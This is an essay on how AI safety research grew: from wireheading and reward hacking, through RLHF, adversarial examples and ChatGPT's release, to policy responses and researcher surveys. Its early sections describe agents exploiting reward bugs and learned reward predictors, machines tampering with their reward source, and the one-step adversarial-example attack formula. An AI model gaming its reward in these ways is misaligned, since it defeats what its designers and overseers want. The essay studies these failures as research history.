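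Reward hacking grew out of a much stranger worry. Writers on advanced AI had discussed "wireheading", in which a machine seizes control of the source of its reward instead of doing its task. If a person supplies the reward, the machine might even coerce or harm that person to get it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, had studied the idea at what Amodei and colleagues called "a more philosophical level". They turned it into a technical question as follows:

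1. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a number, the reward. Designers choose how to calculate the reward, and it only approximates what they want.
2. If some behaviour earns a high reward without accomplishing the task, the agent has no reason to avoid it. A bug in the reward is simply part of how its environment works.
3. This already happened. Agents had exploited glitches to win video games, and an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a timekeeping circuit had produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.
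4. The causes are general. Sensors give an incomplete view, for example, and a measure that tracks success under normal conditions may stop doing so once an agent optimises it. If the robot's reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain. Wireheading is the case in which the agent tampers with whatever calculates the reward.
5. Researchers can test for the problem by adding a "delusion box" to a simulated world. The box lets an agent distort its own perceptions, and the experiment compares how well different training methods keep the agent working on the real task.

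A graduate student could work on step 5 without an opinion about superintelligence. This made the problem easier to adopt but left out part of the original worry, because a simulated robot that closes its eyes is not evidence that a much more capable system would harm people to protect its reward.

Other researchers took up the experiments proposed in "Concrete Problems." *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark and describes some of the later work on side effects. One example is AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments. In one, an agent has to reach its destination without irreversibly changing its surroundings. Literature reviews, including *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), date the growth in publications to about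 2015 or 2016.

### From human preferences to ChatGPT

For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues had suggested training a model to predict people's evaluations, so that people would need to judge only a small sample of an agent's behaviour. A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano from the earlier paper, showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) that this could work on fairly complex tasks. The paper cited both Bostrom's book and "Concrete Problems" for the concern that a system might maximise its reward without doing what people want.

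Their method is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Three processes run at the same time:

1. An agent acts in its environment, and a standard algorithm adjusts it to obtain more predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. A separate neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices to give higher totals to the clips that people prefer.

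If the predictor gives two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the basic method assumes that the probability of a person preferring the first clip is:

P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

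The human judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They took three to five seconds per comparison, and between half an hour and five hours per task. This was enough for agents to learn most of a set of Atari games and simulated robotics tasks without seeing the real score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although it was unclear how anyone could have written a suitable reward for this by hand. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting judgements during training. Otherwise the agent could exploit errors in the predictor, which is a form of the reward hacking that the method was meant to help prevent.

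*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a wider research programme based on learned rewards. OpenAI used learned rewards to train language models, at first for tasks such as summarising text. In early 2022 it introduced InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that was better at following instructions. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate good answers written by people. People then ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored higher. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Christiano, Jan Leike and John Schulman, another author of "Concrete Problems", were among InstructGPT's authors.

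When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it described the system as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slightly different data collection. Safety research had therefore supplied a component of the product, so the release was not entirely an outside event. As with the ozone hole, the credit cannot be neatly divided between the event and the research.

RLHF was only one component of ChatGPT, which also depended on a large language model that safety researchers had not set out to build and on OpenAI's decision to offer it free in a simple chat window. RLHF also drew on work outside AI safety. Christiano and colleagues cite many earlier studies on learning from ratings and rankings, and their formula comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Besides improving safety, Christiano's team wanted to extend reinforcement learning to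 tasks whose goals are hard to specify. Companies that wanted language models to follow instructions would probably have developed something similar, perhaps a few years later.

### Adversarial examples, a topic without a disaster

Another subject became respectable in machine learning during the same years, and nobody credits an event for it. In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and several colleagues reported that they could make an accurate image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that people would not notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a quick way to make them. Let x be the picture and L a measure of the network's error. The attacker works out, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the error, and shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the harmful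 direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

In their best-known example, a network correctly identified a picture of a panda with 58 per cent confidence, then labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

Anyone with a trained network could reproduce adversarial examples, and researchers began competing to devise attacks and defences. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues already treated these examples as a known weakness, warning that an agent might exploit a learned reward in the same way. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped the vocabulary of 383 papers on AI safety, attacks and defences formed one of four clusters. They defined safety broadly and searched for variants of the word "robust", which favours this topic. Even so, a substantial research area had formed without a public disaster.

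The case for AI safety was harder to make than the case for studying adversarial examples, which were a problem in the best existing systems and resembled questions that security researchers had studied for years, such as how spammers get past filters. Bostrom's argument was about machines that did not exist. Papers alone seem to be enough to persuade readers who can check the danger on their own computers, which may be why concern about reward hacking spread more easily among machine learning researchers than concern about the scenarios that had inspired it.

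### Money, networks and earlier advances

The papers may get too much credit, because the same few people were repeatedly involved as funders, grant-holders and authors. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy, sat on the panel that judged the 2015 grants, and was a lead author of "Concrete Problems" in 2016. Christiano attended the Puerto Rico conference, received one of the grants, and co-wrote both "Concrete Problems" and the 2017 paper. Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote "Concrete Problems", attended the Puerto Rico conference, advised Open Philanthropy, and ran a grant-supported workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2016. Daniel Dewey, who helped the institute run the competition, later joined Open Philanthropy and helped assess the results.

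The role of prestige, funding and friendships is a serious objection to the idea that the field succeeded on the strength of its arguments. "Concrete Problems" came from researchers at famous laboratories and universities, so colleagues had reason to take it seriously before reading it. But this support does not count as an event under Birkland's definition, because donors and organisers chose when to act. It also explains RLHF less well than the workshops, because a network of friends could not have made people prefer InstructGPT's answers.

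Advances in AI itself may have acted as smaller events. Selman attributed the change in researchers' views to a "series of events", mainly that machines were finally starting to see and hear. The best-known advance of the period is DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, which won the first game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol on 9 March 2016, the date of Ng's second remark about Mars. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that when the AI policy institute began ten years earlier, its belief that AI would transform the world was speculative, and the most impressive systems were "more or less toys" that played Go and Atari games.

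AlphaGo came too late to explain the conference, the letter or the 2015 grants, but the progress in image and speech recognition came early enough. Selman's account is good evidence that this progress made researchers more willing to listen, since he had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. They still needed papers like "Concrete Problems" to show them what to work on. The advances fit the idea of a focusing event poorly because they were spread over several years and did no visible harm.

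### Little effect on federal documents

The US government seems to have been less affected than the researchers. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 AI policy documents that federal bodies had published or endorsed between 2016 and 2020, and sorted the focusing events they mentioned into "traditional" ones (such as technical advances, victories in games and military competition) and "transformative" ones (protests, scandals and disasters). Forty documents mentioned a traditional event, and only ten a transformative one. Nearly 96 per cent of the events were traditional, as were 84 per cent of the problem indicators. The documents rarely mentioned wrongful arrests or self-driving car crashes, and almost never mentioned the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

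These figures need some care because Schiff coded the documents alone, covered mainly the executive branch, and used a looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's. The traditional category also includes concerns raised by experts, so the 96 per cent does not measure how far officials ignored expert warnings. Ethics was discussed in 57 of the 63 documents, though innovation was the dominant theme in 40. Value alignment, the category closest to Bostrom's concern, was one of five social and ethical problems that together made up about 16 per cent of the problems mentioned.

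The study's findings don't fit well with either explanation of AI safety's rise. Five years after the Puerto Rico letter, both the research and the incidents that had already happened had had little visible effect on federal strategy. Schiff suggests that officials were more willing to act on problems, such as privacy, that engineers seemed to have a technical fix for. In 2019 federal standards officials wrote that it was unclear whether there was enough scientific basis for putting ethical considerations into AI standards. Safety researchers could show them experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, but had few tests that a regulator could require a company to pass.

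## What ChatGPT's release changed in the press, politics and government

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within two months it had about 100 million monthly users, according to Global News (Mannie, 2023). Less than a year after the release, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England, and the British and American governments announced institutes to test for these risks. This was very fast after a decade of small grants and workshops. But a more powerful model, two public statements and a famous scientist's resignation had also followed ChatGPT by then, and some of the people responsible had been working on AI safety for years.

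### An event without a disaster

ChatGPT meets only some of Birkland's conditions for a potential focusing event. It was unusual, it was sudden for nearly everyone outside the field, and officials could try it on the same day as the public. But it did no concentrated harm to any place or group. It arguably revealed harm that could come later, as a near miss does. A near miss shows people a particular accident that almost happened, but with ChatGPT they had to imagine the harm themselves, and could imagine anything from cheating in exams to human extinction.

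Birkland also requires that the main actors could not have planned the event for their own advantage. OpenAI chose the release date but seems to have planned little else. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a report that many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise the launch had happened. Others bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

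Some scholars still call ChatGPT's launch a focusing event. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, apply the term to the launch and the spread of similar tools. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to the launch, which they also call a "media event", a term for a planned public occasion that interrupts people's routines and draws a huge audience. They describe the launch as carefully staged to create a spectacle, which is hard to reconcile with the betting pool.

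Rauchfleisch and colleagues are more convincing about why the launch had such an effect. AI had been an abstract subject for most people, and now they could form an opinion by using it themselves. Yet OpenAI's image generator DALL·E had also been open to the public and caused much less discussion. They suggest the difference arose because more jobs involve writing than making pictures, machine-written text is harder to recognise, and Microsoft soon built the technology into widely used products. Microsoft's integration came after the first surge of interest, so it can only explain why the interest lasted.

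Kingdon's broader usage fits better. ChatGPT came to stand for AI in general, much as the CAT scanner had for expensive medicine, and it gave policymakers first-hand experience of AI. In January 2023 the American congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, calling on Congress to examine AI. If symbols mostly strengthen a vague feeling, as Kingdon thought, ChatGPT would have drawn attention to AI without making clear which danger to worry about. Much would then have depended on who had an interpretation ready.

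### More coverage, and somewhat more alarm

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) measured the change in the press in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering six months on either side of the launch. They then used software to label the "semantic frames" in every sentence about AI, which are types of situation with standard roles. In a headline about why artists are warning against AI-generated images, for example, the word "warning" signals a frame in which the artists are the speaker and the images are the topic.

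The researchers picked out the frames about danger, including deception, weapons and crime. Two people also read 400 of the sentences with these frames, half from before the launch and half from after, and judged what part AI played in each. The ranges below give their two separate counts.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Danger frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
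| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI was the source of danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger sentences about a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |

The language of danger became about a quarter more common, but the volume of coverage grew far more. By these figures, the sites published about 50 articles a month with some language of danger before the launch and about 377 after it. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 317. Readers therefore saw many more warnings mainly because the sites published much more about AI. The subject of the warnings changed more strikingly, with AI the source of danger in about a third of the sentences before the launch and about two-thirds after it.

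The growth in volume is less certain than it looks in the table. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and they report tenfold growth in their abstract but a little over sixfold in their results. They also don't claim that the launch caused the changes. The second half of their period runs to 31 May 2023, so it includes GPT-4's release and the public warnings of that spring. The share of warning frames tripled, and some of those warnings came from people who used the new attention to promote concerns they already had.

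The Twitter study by Rauchfleisch and colleagues comes closer to isolating the launch's effect because its data end on 1 February 2023, before GPT-4. They analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users in 117 countries. People in jobs that need programming or mathematics tended to join the discussion early and to like the tool, while people whose jobs depend on writing joined later and were more sceptical. The conversation became more critical chiefly because sceptics arrived; the early enthusiasts mostly kept their views. The growing criticism in those first two months therefore came largely from people who had reason to fear for their work, a concern quite different from the worry about losing control of AI that Bostrom had made famous.

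The opinion pages of Swedish newspapers show a similar difference. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched for articles published between 2000 and October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Three academics sorted them by the risk central to the argument. "Short-term" meant a concrete, present problem, such as biased facial recognition, and "long-term" meant a hypothetical or existential threat. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, with a large increase in those about short-term risks and a modest one in those about long-term risks. Over the whole period, 31 articles dealt with short-term risks, 11 with long-term risks and 32 with neither.

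Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and people from industry wrote or co-wrote the other three. None were by politicians, campaigning organisations or computer scientists. One mathematician wrote four of them. A few prolific writers can skew a sample this small, and Sweden may be unusual, but the study suggests that the launch drew at least as much attention to present harms as to the concerns that AI safety had started from.

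### Parliaments talked more, though not always differently

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, driven mostly by ethics and regulation. By Birkland's test, which looks for a change in the size of the agenda, this is good evidence that the release had the effect of a focusing event. Local reasons are unlikely to explain why four very different legislatures all turned to the subject at the same time.

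Legislators still focused on different issues in different places. Suter and colleagues report that Americans emphasised defence, while Singaporeans emphasised economic innovation and the workforce. The European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance, and Swiss legislators said comparatively little, mostly about regulation. Each legislature seems to have responded to ChatGPT's release by returning to its existing priorities.

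Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the narratives about AI in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that ChatGPT left them largely unchanged, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German research centre CAIS. The documents kept presenting AI as something that coordinated regulation could govern. Goldmann's related conference paper, *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, found that such "stories of control" also predominated in the German Bundestag. The paper covers only 18 European documents and 25 German ones, but Goldmann coded about 1,400 narratives in them.

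These findings are compatible with Suter's, because a parliament can discuss a subject far more often without changing its narrative about it. The European Union also had less need of a new narrative, since the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and members already had the bill before them when ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 the Parliament added obligations for companies that make the large models behind systems like ChatGPT. ChatGPT's release changed the contents of a law already in progress, much as the ozone hole led governments to tighten a treaty they had already signed.

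### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, on 14 March 2023, but had finished training it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Even without ChatGPT, the public would probably have encountered a powerful language model sometime in 2023, so ChatGPT may have brought the alarm forward by only a few months.

The first organised response came from the Future of Life Institute, which had run the Puerto Rico conference eight years earlier. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter collected 31,810 signatures. It asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", stronger language than the "potential pitfalls"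 mentioned in its 2015 predecessor.

The institute was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense. Besides the pause, the letter asked for regulators dedicated to AI, oversight of very large computing facilities, ways to mark machine-made content, outside audits, liability for harm and public funding for technical safety research. Three weeks later, the institute published a paper of detailed recommendations. To support the claim that AI could pose profound risks, the letter cited twelve works, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and eleven of them predated ChatGPT. The institute was therefore presenting existing arguments to a new audience. The newest part was the call for an immediate pause, which the laboratories did not follow.

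The letter also started an argument about what ChatGPT had shown. The first work on its list was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, co-written by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Bruinsma and colleagues recount that Gebru and several co-authors responded with a statement urging attention to concrete, immediate risks. Birkland expects this kind of dispute after any large event. ChatGPT's release itself caused so little harm that neither side could settle the argument by pointing to the damage.

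### Why Hinton and Bengio spoke out

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both signed the mild letter of 2015. In the spring of 2023 they began to warn publicly that AI could escape human control. Because they had helped invent modern neural networks, it was hard to dismiss them as ignorant of the technology.

Hinton, who was 75, announced in early May that he was leaving Google. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* lists among his reasons his age and a change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. In an interview in The Spectator Australia, Hinton added that people who work for an organisation inevitably censor themselves, and that he could praise Google's conduct more credibly from outside. He said that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than the imitations he was building.

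Hinton had also thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. According to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, companies' progress during 2022 began to worry him. He worked at one of those companies, Google, so he had seen strong language models before the public did. ChatGPT may have made people readier to listen to him, but it probably was not what changed his mind.

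ChatGPT had a more direct effect on Bengio, then scientific director of the Quebec research institute Mila. He told TIME that his reaction to it was "visceral", and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. He signed the pause letter on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

That August, Bengio gave a longer explanation in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, partly to correct a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He wrote that for most of his career he had ignored the possible misuse of his research because the results seemed so far from human abilities, and that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman systems. But he says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*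 that the subject had interested him for about a decade.

Bengio gave this explanation within a year of the event, so it is better evidence than most recollections. He had known the arguments for years and came to regard them as urgent when the technology advanced faster than he expected. In his account, both the research and the release contributed to the change, but this is only one person's experience.

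### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, the textbook authors Russell and Norvig, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

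The statement contained no proposal, so it was easier for people who disagreed about policy to sign it together, and a company with no intention of pausing could endorse it. The wording also had a drawback. The Center for AI Safety noted that none of Meta's leaders had signed, and Meta's chief AI scientist was LeCun, who had signed the mild letter of 2015.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argued that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that governments should build institutions for AI before they were caught off guard. The centre also said that the statement reflected public opinion, citing a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. ChatGPT had made such a poll newsworthy, but the statement's force came mostly from its signatories, several of whom had supported safety research since 2015.

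### How Britain changed course

On 29 March 2023, the day Bengio signed the pause letter, the British government published a policy paper calling its approach to AI "pro-innovation". The paper proposed no new regulator and no immediate legislation. Seven months later, the government hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded an institute to study the dangers of the most advanced models.

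In April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain build and adopt large AI models safely. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June he announced the summit. That same month the taskforce got its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, who had recently published an essay calling for the race towards superhuman AI to slow down. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute.

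*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) argues that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The timing fits, since nothing in the March paper pointed towards a summit about catastrophic risks. But fear only partly explains the institute. The taskforce began partly to give Britain its own capability in a promising industry, and the summit offered the country a leading international role. Officials attached a new problem to an organisation they were already setting up for other reasons, which is consistent with Kingdon's account of policymaking.

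The United States and China were among the countries that signed the declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that governments should cooperate on studying it. Like the Vienna Convention on ozone, the declaration set no limits. Leading companies also agreed to let governments test new models, though no law required them to.

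The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the summit, two days after President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. The institute was part of the federal standards agency, which had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that January. Congress had asked for the framework two years earlier, so this work was under way before ChatGPT's release. In October 2022 the White House had also published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which dealt with discrimination, privacy and unsafe systems.

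Both institutes could start quickly for much the same reasons as CERT. They were small and advisory, and they needed no new law. They could also draw on people who already knew how to look for dangerous behaviour in a model. In April 2024 the American institute appointed Paul Christiano, a lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, as its head of AI safety. By then Christiano had founded a research group that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. Without such people, the governments would have had hardly anyone to do the testing, despite the money and attention.

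### Who else used the window

Other groups can also use a policy window that is open to safety researchers. Khanal and colleagues argue that the arrival of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, helped the largest technology companies concentrate power. They use Kingdon's framework, in which the streams of problems, policies and politics are supposed to be largely independent, and contend that these companies now influence all three.

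A research poster by Khanal and colleagues describes how technology companies influence three streams of policymaking. In the problem stream, they hire leading researchers, pay for academic work and buy much of the advertising that supports journalism, so they can affect which problems people hear about. In the policy stream, they own the digital infrastructure, which makes their own technical solutions look cheap and practical. In the politics stream, they lobby, finance politicians and exchange staff with governments.

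The events of 2023 offer some support. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement, and the companies were guests at the summit that discussed their products. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license powerful models. Critics suspected that licensing would burden smaller rivals more than OpenAI. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) repeats a question from Meredith Whittaker, another critic of the industry, who asked why the developers don't stop if they think the technology is so dangerous.

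Most of the mechanisms that Khanal and colleagues describe existed long before ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how much power the launch added. Congress did not create a licensing agency, and by 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. If he had wanted licensing to keep out competitors, he gave up on it quickly. It seems more likely that the companies gained because governments needed their permission to test the best models.

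Taeihagh, a co-author, has since given a similar account. He told the National University of Singapore in August 2026 that his team had expected more clashes between governments and the companies, but had instead seen a move towards "symbiosis". The team now calls the companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they operate in every stream and in many policy areas at once. Taeihagh also says that governments are far from passive and that public opposition can still stop the companies.

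Others thought the response was too narrow. *Governance fix for generative AI?* examined the early work of the G7, the OECD and the Bletchley summit, and found that it framed the issue largely as a choice between existential and immediate risks, which experts would manage while society adapted. Ulnicane calls this a "governance fix" and argues that the public should have had a say in what the technology was for. The criticism is fair as a description of Bletchley, though a large public panel would have taken much longer to set up. Officials acted within months partly because the experts' agenda was ready and nobody had prepared a public consultation on the purpose of AI.

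### The institutes lose the word "safety"

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on its first day, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented this as a move away from regulation. The international summits also changed their names, from "AI Safety" at Bletchley to "AI Action" in Paris in February 2025 and "AI Impact" in New Delhi a year later.

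The first renaming came a little over two years after ChatGPT's release and the second about two and a half years after, close to Birkland's limit for an event's effect on the agenda. "Safety" had evidently stopped being a useful word for governments that wanted investment and growth. But both bodies survived a change of government and kept testing models for national security risks. In July 2025 the British institute also launched a £15 million fund for research on the original problem of keeping advanced AI under control. Peters and Hogwood would expect this, since the subject had already cleared their "hurdle of legitimacy".

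International rules made less progress. In March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues judged in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that binding coordination on many aspects of AI had become close to impossible. The United States and China were each seeking an advantage over the other. The European Union had shifted its emphasis from safety to competitiveness, and Britain had promised legislation but focused on attracting American investment. Most of what governments had agreed on concerned transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint.

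Wilkinson and colleagues think only a crisis with visible damage is likely to break this deadlock, which implies that ChatGPT's release was not such a crisis. They recommend preparing for one now, with draft treaties that governments could adopt at short notice and agreed limits on unacceptable risks. They also want the AI safety and security institutes to have formal powers to respond in an emergency, rather than only to advise and monitor.

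## Whether researchers changed their minds or their work after ChatGPT

Most AI researchers already wanted more safety research before ChatGPT came out. In the summer of 2022, 69 per cent of those who answered a survey thought society should give it more priority. In October 2023, after GPT-4 and the public warnings of that spring, the figure was 70 per cent. Their published work changed much more. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 370 in 2024.

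### Opinion moved before the release

The figures on opinion come from four surveys of people who had recently published at major AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 survey. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues) reported a 2019 survey that included a similar question. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace belongs to, repeated most of the original survey and published the results as *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the only one of the four surveys conducted after ChatGPT's release.

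All four asked how much priority safety research should have compared with what it had at the time.

| Survey | Whom the researchers asked | Replies | Want more or much more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May–June 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 (21%) | 48% |
| September–October 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018, and some from the 2016 survey | 524 (17%) | 68% |
| June–August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 (17%) | 69% |
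| October 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 (15%), of whom 1,329 got this question | 70% |

Sources differ slightly on the 2016 figure, though the gap is small compared with the later rise of about 20 points. The original paper gives 48 per cent in its text, but a table in its appendix lists 35 per cent for "more" and 12 per cent for "much more", which add up to 47, probably because of rounding. Zhang and colleagues give 49 per cent, as does AI Impacts' 2022 page, which puts "much more" at 14 per cent without explaining the revision. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives only "nearly half".

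A change of wording could explain some of the rise between 2016 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues described safety as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would oppose. The 2016 survey had defined it in terms of reducing risks, and its examples included long-term existential risks. But AI Impacts returned to the 2016 definition in 2022 and still got 69 per cent, so most of the rise seems to be real. The share asking for "much more" also grew, from 12 or 14 per cent in 2016 to 33 per cent in 2022, and AI Impacts reported a similar share, about a third, in 2023.

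The 2016 survey closed on 28 June, the same month that "Concrete Problems" appeared, so support for safety research grew in the years when that paper and the work that followed it were spreading. This timing rules out ChatGPT as the cause, but it does not prove that the research persuaded anyone, since AI was also improving quickly and many respondents to the later surveys were probably new to the field.

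The difference between 69 and 70 per cent is well within sampling error, which is about four points even if everyone who replied in 2022 answered this question. A small rise after ChatGPT could have gone unnoticed, but not one as large as the rise before it.

The same surveys did show a large change in forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, respondents' combined forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the October 2023 survey. Researchers had evidently changed their forecasts in response to advances since the 2022 survey, but they wanted about as much additional safety research as before.

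They also did not become more worried about the worst outcomes. The share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance that such machines would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run (for example, human extinction) fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023. The median estimate was 5 per cent in both years. Answers to direct questions about extinction hardly changed.

The surveys also included Stuart Russell's argument that a capable system may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. The share who called this a very important problem, or one of the most important in the field, was 39 per cent in 2016, 58 per cent in 2022 and 54 per cent in 2023. The share who called it one of the most important fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2023. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so the small differences between 2022 and 2023 may be noise, but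 the answers show no sign that concern about the problem rose after ChatGPT.

### What the surveys leave open

Opinion may have changed even though the share of respondents who wanted safety research to have a higher priority stayed at 70 per cent, because they were asked to compare the priority they wanted with the current level. By October 2023, the British government had set up its taskforce and the heads of the leading laboratories had signed the statement on extinction. Someone who had wanted a moderate increase in 2022, and thought it had now happened, should have answered "about the same". Since the share asking for more did not fall, respondents may have wanted a higher absolute level of safety research than a year earlier. Or most of them may have answered without thinking much about the current level.

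Wanting society to give a subject more priority is also easier than working on it. The share of respondents who thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI is a better sign of changed priorities, and it rose from about 8 per cent in 2016 to 27 per cent in 2022. However, 40 per cent in 2022 still thought it less valuable, and Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 did not generally consider it more valuable either.

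Many researchers also remained sceptical of the public alarm. In 2023, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Thirty-five per cent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 per cent said faster progress would.

Most people invited to take the surveys did not reply. In 2016, those who replied had spent less time in the field than those who did not (an average of 8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations. The 2016 and 2023 invitations avoided describing the subject so that people with strong views would not be more likely to take part. The 2023 survey covered a wider range of venues than the earlier ones, but Grace and colleagues checked some of the answers and found that NeurIPS and ICML authors had very similar opinions to the rest.

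A more important limit is that the 2023 survey went to people who had published in 2022, so almost all of them had started in AI research before ChatGPT's release. If ChatGPT attracted new researchers who cared more about safety, the survey would have missed them.

No later survey of comparable size seems to have repeated the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which many AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety, and those who knew least were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to learn them. In another recent survey, only 3 per cent of AI researchers mentioned existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. That is compatible with 70 per cent support for safety research, because safety research,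 as defined in the surveys, covers many subjects besides extinction.

### How many safety papers there are

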